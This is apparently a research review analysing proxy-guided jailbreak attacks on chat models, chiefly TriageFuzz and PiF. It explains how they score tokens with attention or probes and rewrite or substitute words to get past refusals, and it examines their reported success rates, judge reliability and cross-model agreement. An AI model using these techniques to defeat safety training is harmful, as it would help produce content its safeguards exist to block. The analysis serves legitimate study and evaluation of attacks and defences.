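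An attacker could also use the probe to check the token scores by deleting each token in turn, measuring how far the refusal score falls, and comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking by attention. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison, so there is no direct evidence that the tokens with the most attention are the ones that raise the refusal score.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

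Even with the right head, attention weights may not show which words a model relies on. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly using text classifiers with a single attention mechanism on top of a recurrent network.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with gradients and with deletion. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of words. A τ of 0.3 means that two methods put 65% of pairs in the same order. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On newsgroup posts, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

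Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended most to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the output stayed at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same output, so highlighting the words with the most attention is a misleading way to explain a prediction.

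Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test closer to what an attacker needs. They set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier changed its decision. This often took fewer removals than random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that processed words in context, ordering by gradient took fewer removals than ordering by attention for more than half of the texts. When they removed only one item, the decision stayed the same in 84% to 90% of cases, whether they chose the item with the most attention or a random one. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

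In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention and its other parameters together, so replacing the attention weights by hand creates a combination that training would not have produced. They also point out that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible. On some of the datasets, learned attention was unnecessary. On a set of news articles, a model that gave every word equal weight had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention.

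In an experiment directly relevant to proxies, they took attention weights from a recurrent network and used them in a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. On IMDB reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the borrowed weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend to different words. The learned weights therefore contained information about word importance that a different model could use. However, the simpler classifier was trained with those weights, while an attacker's target is not trained with the proxy's.

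Bastings and Filippova think the argument overlooks the simpler question of why to use attention at all when other methods measure word importance directly. An attention weight describes one step inside the network, and by that point the hidden state at a word's position may already contain information from other words. Gradient times input covers the whole path from the word to the output and needs only one more backward pass. This objection applies fully to TriageFuzz because the attacker has complete access to the proxy. Chen and colleagues cite both critical papers from 2019, but only as background on self-attention.

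The older results may not carry over to chat models, which have hundreds of attention heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the debate concerned encoder classifiers and describes the question as still contested. The Polish study provides some evidence from transformers, although its models were also classifiers. Words chosen by attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers, changed about 8% of RoBERTa's answers, slightly more than with the plain gradient but less than with integrated gradients or SHAP.

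*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a text-generating model told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received an average of 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide larger differences in a few heads.

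An attacker needs only the top few words, and two methods whose rankings have a low τ can still agree on those. On this evidence, attention probably beats random choice at finding important words, but other methods the attacker could run on the same proxy would probably do better.

### What a single head leaves out

TriageFuzz uses only one attention head. That would be reasonable if one head controlled refusal, and in some models one head has a large effect. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) removed the most important head from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 4% to 64%. But the study chose the head separately for each request, while TriageFuzz uses the same head for all of them.

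*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) got nearly the opposite result. It identified "safety heads" in Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma models and switched off up to 20 at a time, which eliminated at most one refusal per model, out of 39, 49 and 50. This result is probably the more relevant of the two because TriageFuzz's default proxy is a Llama 3.1 model. However, the studies identified their heads in different ways, so part of the disagreement may come from the methods rather than the models.

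Self-repair may also affect which head the search in TriageFuzz picks. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* notes that when researchers remove one component of a language model, others can partly compensate. A head can therefore be important in normal use and still have a small Δ. The search may pick the head that is hardest to replace, and the scores would then leave out other heads that respond to different words in the prompt.

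Switching off a head tests its whole output, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. TriageFuzz scores tokens by the weights alone, so a token with a weight of 0.5 and a tiny value vector scores five times as high as one with a weight of 0.1 and a large value vector, even though it can contribute less to the output. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot identify words that make a refusal less likely, whereas deletion scores can.

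Using all the heads is better only if the attacker weights them sensibly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that a simple average over heads is accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. They show why with a question about the length of a field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to unrelated text.

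Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

s(i) = Σ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(i), summed over all layers l and heads h

Aₗₕ(i) is the attention that token i receives through head h in layer l, averaged over the tokens of the reply. To find the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random parts of many training texts, measure how much less likely the model's original reply becomes, and fit the coefficients to predict those changes. After training, AT2 can score new texts without deleting anything. It performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for each text, using a fraction of the computation.

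TriageFuzz amounts to setting one head's coefficient in this formula to 1 and the others to 0, and it chooses that head by the change in u₁ instead of by the effect of removing words. AT2 would need only the proxy, with no queries to the target. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on answers drawn from supplied documents and from a model's own reasoning, and the heads useful for those answers may not be the ones that matter for refusals.

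## How do jailbreak attacks use the scores, and what success do they report?

TriageFuzz and Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF) use token scores in opposite ways. TriageFuzz, by Chen and colleagues, rewrites the words that score highest for refusal. PiF, by Lin and colleagues, replaces low-scoring words to spread importance evenly over the prompt. If "buy" and "bread" had the highest scores in the harmless question "Where can I buy fresh bread?", TriageFuzz would rephrase the part about buying bread, while PiF would change a word such as "can" or "fresh".

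TriageFuzz therefore risks changing the request itself, while PiF leaves the most revealing words where the target can still read them.

### How TriageFuzz searches for a prompt

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs until one makes it fail. TriageFuzz applies the idea to prompts, starting from a single harmful request. Each round has four steps:

1. The proxy scores the tokens of every current prompt, and the rewriting model uses the scores to pick the phrases to change.
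2. The rewriting model writes new versions that differ mainly in those phrases. It can adjust the surrounding words to keep the text grammatical, and it sees the target's reply to the previous version.
3. The attack sends every new version to the target. It stops if a judge counts one of the replies as a success.
4. If none succeeds, the proxy gives each new version a refusal score, and the versions with the lowest scores get the most rewrites in the next round.

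The last step uses a softmax over the negative refusal scores. If version i has refusal score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/τ)

The attack multiplies each version's weight by the number of new versions it can write in a round, then rounds the result to get that version's share. A version whose share rounds to zero drops out. Suppose two versions have refusal scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the temperature τ is 0.25, and the attack can write ten new versions. The two exponentials are exp(−3.6) = 0.027 and exp(−1.6) = 0.202, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The shares of ten are 1.2 and 8.8, which round to one and nine. At a temperature of 1, the split would be four and six.

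The refusal score has no effect in the first round, because there is only one prompt to rewrite and it gets the whole allocation. With ten versions a round, a budget of 25 queries covers two and a half rounds, so the score would influence at most 15 queries. TriageFuzz computes the refusal scores only after the target has answered, so they never stop a prompt from being sent. The attacker could compute them earlier and discard the least promising versions without using any queries.

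New versions of a prompt replace the ones they came from, so the changes build up each round. To keep prompts close to the original request, TriageFuzz relies on the judge and on the rewriting model, which is instructed to keep the original aim. It does not measure how far a prompt has moved from that request.

Chen and colleagues report running all models at temperature 0, where a model gives the same output for the same input. They do not explain how the rewriting model then produced several different versions of one prompt.

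### TriageFuzz's results

Chen and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that includes cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. They used the default Llama 3.1 proxy, with Vicuna 13B as the rewriting model. They attacked six open-weight models and three commercial services, treating all nine as black boxes.

The judge was MD-Judge, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to detect replies that violate a safety policy.

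The main comparisons were with three other black-box attacks, none of which uses token scores. PAIR uses a model to rewrite the whole prompt after each refusal. TAP does the same along several branches and abandons the weak ones. GPTFuzz alters known jailbreak templates.

| Target | TriageFuzz, 10 queries | TriageFuzz, 25 queries | Best other attack, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70.5% | 96.0% | 74.0% (PAIR) |
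| Gemma 2 9B | 59.0% | 93.5% | 58.0% (PAIR) |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 88.0% | 48.5% (TAP) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.5% | 88.0% | 62.0% (PAIR) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.0% | 94.5% | 76.0% (TAP) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% (TAP) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 94.0% | 74.0% (PAIR) |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 84.0% | 61.5% (PAIR) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.5% | 80.5% | 28.0% (PAIR) |

TriageFuzz did best on every target. On Gemma 7B it reached 90% success with a budget of 18 queries, while the best of the other attacks needed 62. This 71% reduction is presumably the source of the paper's headline claim of "over 70% fewer queries". TriageFuzz's lead ranged from 11.5 percentage points on the smaller Qwen model to 52.5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

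Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be for a sample of 200 requests. A sample of that size would give the GPT-4o result a margin of error of about 5 points either way, much smaller than TriageFuzz's 22.5-point lead over PAIR.

TriageFuzz's results on the commercial services are close to what repeated attempts with a fixed chance of success would produce. Its 50% success rate on GPT-4o after ten queries corresponds to a chance of about 7% per query. At that chance, the rate after 25 queries would be 82%, close to the 84% reported. The same calculation gives 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, both almost exactly as reported. Later rounds may still have produced better prompts than earlier ones, since the requests that remain after ten failed queries are probably the hardest. At a fixed 7% chance, about 93 of every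 100 prompts that TriageFuzz sent to GPT-4o failed. PAIR's 61.5% corresponds to just under 4% per query, so TriageFuzz's prompts were roughly twice as likely to work.

Counting a request as a success if any of 25 attempts succeeds also gives the judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a request that fails all 25 times would still have about a 40% chance of counting as a success.

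Chen and colleagues acknowledge relying on an automated judge but argue that their comparisons hold because the same judge scored every attack. That would be right if the judge made the same mistakes on every attack's replies, but judges can favour some attacks over others. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results with three judges. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first with two of the judges and last with the third. They read the 50 replies that one judge had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

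A similar problem could affect TriageFuzz when a rewrite changes the question. MD-Judge checks for policy violations, and a reply can violate a policy without fulfilling the original request. The lead over PAIR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably too large for this to explain fully, but the smaller leads are less certain.

### How PiF flattens importance

PiF uses BERT-Large as its default proxy and changes one word at a time, for 20 rounds, or 50 when the target is a GPT model. Each round, it recalculates the perceived importance of every word and picks one of the lowest-scoring words at random, favouring the lowest. It then uses BERT to generate replacements that fit and chooses the one that most changes how BERT completes the sentence about the prompt's intent. It keeps the new word only if the whole sentence stays similar enough to the previous version.

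PiF doesn't directly measure how evenly importance is spread across words, but it probably makes the spread more even because it repeatedly selects the words that matter least at the time. If a new word gains importance, PiF becomes less likely to select it again. The words that carry the intent then make up a smaller share of the total importance, even though PiF never changes them.

BERT suggests replacements that fit the context but can differ in meaning from the original word, although Lin and colleagues describe them as synonyms. In "The soup was cold and bland", "hot" fits as well as "cold". The similarity check is supposed to reject such changes, but it compares each new version of the sentence only with the previous version, so many small changes can add up to a large one. In one of the paper's examples, PiF replaced a verb with "but".

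All five of the successful prompts printed in the paper place the altered request inside a fixed frame of extra text that encourages the target to comply. The published algorithm does not include this frame, and none of the paper's ablations removes it, so the frame may account for some of the reported success.

PiF also uses the target's replies. The printed algorithm sends the target only the finished prompt, but Lin and colleagues report an average of 2.9 queries per request on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, so the attack must also try intermediate versions. They tested another version that uses the proxy to make seven changes to the prompt and then queries the target once. It succeeded on 73% of requests against the same model, compared with 100% for the normal version. This test isolates the proxy's guidance better than any other in the paper because the target gives no feedback.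 However, the success rate still depends on a very lenient judge.

### What PiF's success rate counts

That judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An attack counts as successful if the reply contains none of them. By this measure, PiF succeeded on 97.7% of the 520 requests in AdvBench when the target was GPT-4. The two main baselines, PAIR and GCG, succeeded on 85.6% and 27.2%. GCG uses a proxy's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request.

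Lin and colleagues ran simplified versions of both baselines, leaving out PAIR's judge model and GCG's option of optimising on several proxies at once. With its recommended settings, GCG reached a 46.9% success rate.

Lin and colleagues also used a stricter test to measure PiF's success against GPT-4. They counted an attack as successful only if both the phrase list and GPT-4 classed it as a success, with GPT-4 judging whether the reply contained anything potentially harmful. PiF's success rate fell to 63.6%.

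PiF got GPT-4 to reply without any of the listed refusal phrases on about 508 of 520 requests, but GPT-4 judged the reply harmful on only about 331 of them. If those judgments are right, the other 177 or so, more than a third of the successes behind the 97.7% figure, were harmless replies.

The true share is probably higher, because the two figures come from different runs. For the stricter result, the attack used GPT-4's verdict while searching and could continue until a reply passed both tests. Applying the second test afterwards to the replies behind the 97.7% figure would probably have given less than 63.6%. The GPT-4 test was also easy to pass, because GPT-4 judged only whether the reply contained anything potentially negative or harmful, not whether it fulfilled the request.

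The choice of judge also affects the comparison with other attacks. When judged by phrase matching, PiF beat ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and nests them inside other tasks, by 26 percentage points. When both tests were used, its lead was less than 5 points. Lin and colleagues took ReNeLLM's figures from its original paper, so even this small lead may come from differences in the set-up.

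The results are least impressive on a third measure, in which GPT-3.5 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. A reply scores 1 if it refuses, 2 if it gives only a warning or general information, and 3 if it engages with the request without including anything glaringly inappropriate. Only replies with explicitly prohibited content score 4 or 5, and a reply scores 5 only if it does everything the request asked for.

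The last column of this table is an upper limit calculated from the mean. No reply can score below 1, so if the mean is 2.53, at most 51% of replies can have scored 4 or more.

| Target | Success by phrase matching | Mean harmfulness (1 to 5) | Largest possible share scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 99.8% | 4.63 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 4.30 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 4.01 | 100% |
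| Llama 2 13B | 100.0% | 3.87 | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 2.53 | 51% |
| o1-preview | 93.1% | 2.50 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.4% | 2.45 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4% | 1.74 | 25% |

Most replies from the open-weight models appear to be harmful as well as free of refusal phrases. On the commercial models, phrase matching greatly overstates the attack's success. The gap is largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where phrase matching gives a success rate of 79.4% but the average reply falls between a refusal and a warning.

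The wording of the phrase list may explain part of the Claude result. The list includes "I can't provide" and "I can't assist" but not "I can't help", so a reply consisting only of "I can't help with that" would count as a successful jailbreak. The list also includes "OpenAI" and "unethical", so a fully harmful answer containing either word would count as a refusal.

An attack can count as a success even when the reply contains little harmful content, as in the one GPT-4 reply that Lin and colleagues print. The original request was for fake news that would cause panic. PiF's changes made the request barely grammatical, and GPT-4 replied with a story about scientists detecting an alien signal, which contains no refusal phrase.

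### How far judges can be trusted

Across their eight attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 68.3% by phrase matching but 26.8% when a Qwen3 model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For PAIR on Llama 2, the rates were 88% and 8%.

They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each. Phrase matching counted every request as a success at least once. The Qwen3 judge counted half of them as successes, although some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated. Given enough attempts, a success rate near 100% by phrase matching is therefore possible with no attack at all, so a non-refusal is weak evidence that an attack worked. PiF made far fewer attempts per request, so luck can't explain all of its results on Llama 2.

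A model judge is usually better than a phrase list, but it can still greatly overcount or undercount harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful. Three general chat models flagged fewer harmless replies but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. PiF's 63.6% could therefore be too low if GPT-4 missed many harmful replies, or too high because of the lenient question.

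Measured success depends on what the judge is asked as well as on which model does the judging. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that judging methods differed substantially in how well they agreed with human labels, even when they used the same underlying model.

An attack correctly judged successful may still produce a poor answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when they answer under a jailbreak, using subjects such as mathematics where answers are easy to check. The loss varied widely between attacks with similar success rates and had no clear correlation with success rate. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues checked the accuracy of the answers their attacks obtained.

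The success rates reported for TriageFuzz and PiF are not comparable. They are almost identical on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 80.5% for TriageFuzz and 79.4% for PiF. But TriageFuzz counted an attack as successful if MD-Judge classed the reply as unsafe, while PiF only required the reply to avoid the phrases on a list. The papers also used different requests and query limits. TriageFuzz probably did considerably better on this target, but nobody appears to have tested the two side by side.

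### An independent test of PiF

In *Babel*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested PiF with its original settings on four commercial models, using 300 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers then read every reply it had flagged and removed the false positives.

| Target | PiF's success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 82.00% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.67% | 25 |
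| GPT-4o | 37.67% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.67% | 49 |

These results are much more uneven than the original ones. PiF still worked on most requests to Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its success is not just an artefact of phrase matching, but it almost never worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attack also took many more queries than the 2.9 that Lin and colleagues reported for Llama 2.

The two studies tested different target models, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack, so they had little reason to get the best out of PiF. But their human check is an important advantage over the original study, and the very low success rate on Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with the low harmfulness score that Lin and colleagues themselves found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

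### Older targets and newer models

All the targets in the two original papers date from 2024 or earlier. This is unsurprising for PiF, which Lin and colleagues published in early 2025, but Chen and colleagues published TriageFuzz in 2026, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already well behind the leading models. Wang and colleagues tested slightly newer models, the most recent from early 2025. There appears to be no published test of either attack on a model released in 2026.

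The closest evidence comes from tests of PAIR and TAP, the two attacks that came nearest to TriageFuzz. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran both on recent Claude models with up to 7,826 harmful requests. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% to Claude Fable 5.1. PAIR, which was tested on only some categories of harm, succeeded on 7.7% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 4.7% to Fable 5.

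In Chen and colleagues' tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TAP reached a success rate of 24.5% and PAIR 28% with 25 queries. Franco's PAIR had a lower success rate, even with up to 96 attempts per request. Stricter judging is part of the reason, and better safety training may be too. In the PAIR attack on Opus 4.8, PAIR's own scorer flagged successes at a rate that works out to about 49% of requests. The five-judge panel confirmed fewer than one in six of them, lowering the rate to 7.7%.

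Newer models are not always harder to attack. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against TAP. A simpler attack, which rephrases the request persuasively in a single attempt, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 and 0.4% to Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have widened the gap.

Other recent tests also show large differences between companies. *Proprietary problems*, a report by Cisco, which sells security products, covers 15 commercial models. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks spread over several conversation turns succeeded 8% to 88% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were among the most resistant to single prompts, which succeeded 2.2% and 2.7% of the time, but multi-turn attacks on them succeeded 11.2% and 24.7% of the time.

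Attacks that use proxy models still work against newer targets. *JailBound* (2026) searched for jailbreak prompts on an open-weight Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and then tried them on commercial models. Its method differs from TriageFuzz and PiF, but it also relies on what an attacker learns from one model carrying over to another. The average success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The GPT-5.1 rate was only slightly below the 36.3% for GPT-4o, and the Gemini 3 Pro rate was higher than the 36.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

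*JailBound* also compared two ways of choosing prompts on the proxy. Prompts chosen to maximize the proxy's own score did worse on every target reported, by 8 to 19 percentage points, probably because they were tailored too closely to the proxy.

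## Do different models agree on which tokens matter?

The main evidence that TriageFuzz can use a proxy's token scores concerns agreement on whole prompts. Other researchers have compared token scores directly, mostly on ordinary documents, or tested whether one model's scores are useful for another. A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee the same on the others.

### Measuring agreement

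Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two models put the same items. If there are n items without ties, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 1 means two models rank the tokens in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. Unrelated rankings average 0. Top-k overlap is the share of one model's k highest-scoring tokens that are also in the other model's top k. For n tokens, two random rankings overlap by k/n on average, which is 10% for the top three of 30 tokens.

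For an attacker who plans to change three tokens, the top-3 overlap is more useful than the correlation, and the two can differ widely. Suppose two models rank 30 tokens identically, except that each model's top three are fourth to sixth in the other's ranking. The correlation is 0.99, but the overlap is zero. If the models instead agree on the top three and order the other 27 at random, the overlap is 100% and the correlation averages only 0.27.

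*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also argued against judging explanations by rank correlation. It generally found little correlation between explanation methods, especially on transformers, and noted that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. Measuring top-k overlap instead requires choosing k, and there is no systematic way to do that across models and datasets. In an attack, however, k can be the number of words the attacker intends to change.

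Different tokenizers make either measure harder to compute. One model might split "unsalted" into "uns" and "alted", and another into "un" and "salted", so no token in one list matches a token in the other. One solution is to copy each token's score onto all its characters and compare the scores character by character. If "uns" scores 0.1 and "salted" scores 0.3, the letter "s" gets 0.1 from the first model and 0.3 from the second. Long words then count for more than short ones because they have more letters. Averaging the scores within each word avoids this but hides disagreement inside the word. Agreement figures therefore depend partly on how the researchers aligned the tokens. The mismatch doesn't prevent an attack, because the attacker sends the target plain text.

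### Agreement on prompts

Chen and colleagues computed refusal scores for a held-out mixture of harmless prompts and harmful requests from AdvBench, then correlated the scores between models. The rank correlations averaged about 0.60 at the first layer but varied widely between pairs of models. They were close to 0.90 for most pairs at the reference layer, where harmful and harmless prompts first separate clearly, and averaged about 0.85 at the last layer.

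The correlation of 0.90 may overstate how closely the models agree, because much of it could come from the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. If half the prompts were harmful, and two models both scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one but otherwise ordered the prompts at random, their rank correlation would still be about 0.75 (this calculation is not in the paper).

To see why, spread the ranks evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. Within each half, the ranks cover half the range, so their variance is a quarter as large, or 1/48. The split between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for the other three quarters, and the models agree on it perfectly. If r is the correlation within each half, the overall correlation is

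ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

A correlation of 0.90 therefore implies an r of about 0.6, and 0.85 implies about 0.4. The models still agree, but much less than the reported correlations suggest.

Chen and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two sets, so the real mixture may not have been equal. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, perfect separation contributes 3p(1 − p) to the correlation, which is largest when p is one half. With 80% harmful prompts, it contributes only 0.48, so a correlation of 0.90 would imply a within-group r of about 0.8. AdvBench contains 520 requests, so a small harmless set could easily have produced such a mixture. Without the sizes, we can't tell whether the within-group agreement was moderate or strong.

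The way Chen and colleagues trained the probes also favours agreement. Each model had its own probe, but all the probes learned to separate the same harmful prompts from the same harmless ones. Probes trained on the same labels should largely agree on new prompts from the same two sources, even if the models themselves refuse different requests. The correlation is already 0.60 at the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, so the probes may be picking up vocabulary or phrasing.

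For an attacker, only the correlation across harmful prompts matters, because every prompt in the attack is a version of a harmful request.

### Agreement on internal structure

Chen and colleagues also compared u₁, the first singular vector of each model's hidden states for the harmful prompts. This vector has one number per prompt. The cosine similarity of these vectors was high for nearly every pair of models. They conclude that the models organise harmful requests in similar ways.

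The comparison has the same weakness as TriageFuzz's search for an attention head. Unless the researchers first subtracted the average hidden state, u₁ may mostly reflect what the prompts have in common. The following example is again an analysis of the method, not a result from the paper. Suppose one model represents three prompts with the hidden states (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), and a second model represents them as (20, −3), (20, 3) and (20, 0). Both models have a u₁ of (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so the cosine similarity is 1. But only the second coordinates distinguish the prompts, and their correlation between the two models is −0.5.

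Real vectors would not be perfectly uniform, but their cosine can still be high. If the entries of each vector vary by 20% around a positive average, and the variation is unrelated between the two models, the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.96.

Chen and colleagues describe the hidden states as "normalised", which could mean that they shifted every coordinate to an average of zero. That would remove the problem, but it would also make the sign of u₁ arbitrary, so many pairs of models would show strongly negative similarities unless the researchers corrected for it. Uncentred data would instead produce consistently high positive values. Even a sound version of this test would show only that models arrange whole prompts alike, because it does not compare tokens.

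### Two chat models and one request

Lin and colleagues compare tokens in only one worked example. They measured perceived importance for a five-word harmful request on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models.

| Position of word | Share on 7B model | Rank | Share on 13B model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.31 | 1 |
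| 4 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.27 | 2 |

The rank correlation is about 0.87, and random orderings of five words would match this well only about 5% of the time. The models disagree on which word matters most, so the top-1 overlap is zero, but they share the same top two words, so the top-2 overlap is 100%. Both models give those two words 58% of the total importance.

Because the two models disagree, an attacker who used the smaller one to pick a single word would miss the larger model's most important word. But TriageFuzz rewrites up to three phrases, so it would probably include both models' most important words.

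This is nearly the best case for a proxy, since the two models come from the same developer and family. BERT, PiF's default proxy, seems to agree less well. In Lin and colleagues' demonstration of PiF on the same request, the third word was among the three least important on BERT, but it ranks first on the 13-billion-parameter model. PiF is supposed to leave important words alone, but it had about a 30% chance of choosing this one to replace.

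### Text optimised on the proxy

Models agree less when an attack has fitted the text to one of them. Lin and colleagues scored the same request again after GCG, the gradient-based attack, had added 19 tokens optimised on the smaller Llama 2 model. The added tokens received 63% of the importance on that model and 35% on the larger one. PAIR added 130 tokens, which received 67% on the smaller model and 43% on the larger one.

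Lin and colleagues argue that these attacks fit the added text too closely to the proxy's parameters. To test this, they swapped the two halves of the GCG string without changing the model. The string's share fell from 63% to 40%, so its effect depended heavily on the exact order of the tokens. For PAIR, swapping the text before the request with the text after it reduced the share from 67% to 49%.

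The percentages need some care because the GCG string makes up 19 of the 24 tokens, or 79%. Even on the proxy, an added token gets about 3% of the total on average, compared with 7% or 8% for each word of the request. The string draws importance away from the request as much through its length as through the strength of any one token. The percentages also appear to come from a softmax, which preserves the order of the scores but not their proportions.

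To show that PiF depends less on its proxy, Lin and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the source and target models' importance scores for every token. The totals on AdvBench were 12,936 for GCG, 9,265 for PAIR and 1,868 for PiF. They conclude that PiF's importance scores change five to seven times less on transfer than those of GCG and PAIR.

But this sum grows with the length of the text, and PiF is the only one of the three attacks that doesn't add any. If the added lengths in the worked example are typical, a 15-token request becomes 34 tokens under GCG and 145 under PAIR. The average difference per token would then be about 380 for GCG, 64 for PAIR and 125 for PiF. PAIR's average would be lower, and therefore better, than PiF's for any request shorter than about 33 tokens. Length cannot explain GCG's result, because GCG has a higher total than PAIR with far fewer tokens.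 The scores also use raw logit changes, which may be on different scales in different models. The comparison supports the claim that GCG's text fits its proxy too closely, but it is little evidence of whether PiF transfers better than PAIR.

### Agreement on tokens in ordinary text

Much larger studies exist for text that has nothing to do with refusals. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models from 38 families, with between 0.27 billion and 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. They measured the total attention paid to each token:

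a(s) ∝ Σₕ Σₜ Aₕ(s, t) · ‖Wₕvₕ(s)‖

Here Aₕ(s, t) is the attention weight from position t to token s in head h. The last factor is the size of the information the head passes on from token s. TriageFuzz's score omits this factor. To compare models with different tokenizers, Maiorca and colleagues copied the scores onto characters. They also removed the average effect of position, so that a shared tendency to score tokens at the start of a document highly, for example, would not count as agreement.

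Each model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, but only 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. Removing punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly, so the agreement doesn't come from all the models attending to full stops.

An attacker has one proxy, not a consensus of 66 models. Averaging many models cancels out their individual quirks, so a model agrees more with the consensus than with another single model. If the quirks are unrelated, an agreement of 0.87 with the consensus corresponds to about 0.76 between a typical pair of models.

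Two models can agree quite closely on which tokens receive attention, even though attention is an imperfect guide to which tokens affect either model's output. Maiorca and colleagues measured influence, which is how strongly a small change to a token's embedding affects the model's later predictions. Across 16 models, the correlation with the consensus was 0.86 for attention and 0.77 for influence. The influence figure corresponds to about 0.62 for a typical pair of models, by the same calculation. In a small Qwen2.5 model, attention and influence had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other.

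Maiorca and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the agreement. Suppose two models give nearly the same logits for a text, and still do after a small change to any one token's embedding. If neither model's output curves sharply, their rates of change must also be similar, just as two smooth curves that stay close together must have similar slopes. With some further assumptions about how predictions depend on earlier tokens, their theorem limits how far the two models' influence scores can differ. Consistent with the theory, among 26 pairs of models with shared tokenizers, pairs with closer predictions tended to agree more on influence and on attention. The link doesn't require a model to have an attention mechanism, since the influence scores of Mamba and RWKV-4, which have none, matched other models' attention about as well as a transformer's did.

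The theorem gives less assurance for refusals. Models trained on similar text make similar predictions on ordinary documents, but each developer's safety training can make their predictions differ after a harmful request. If one model starts an apology and the other starts an answer, their logits are far apart and the theorem gives no guarantee about their token scores.

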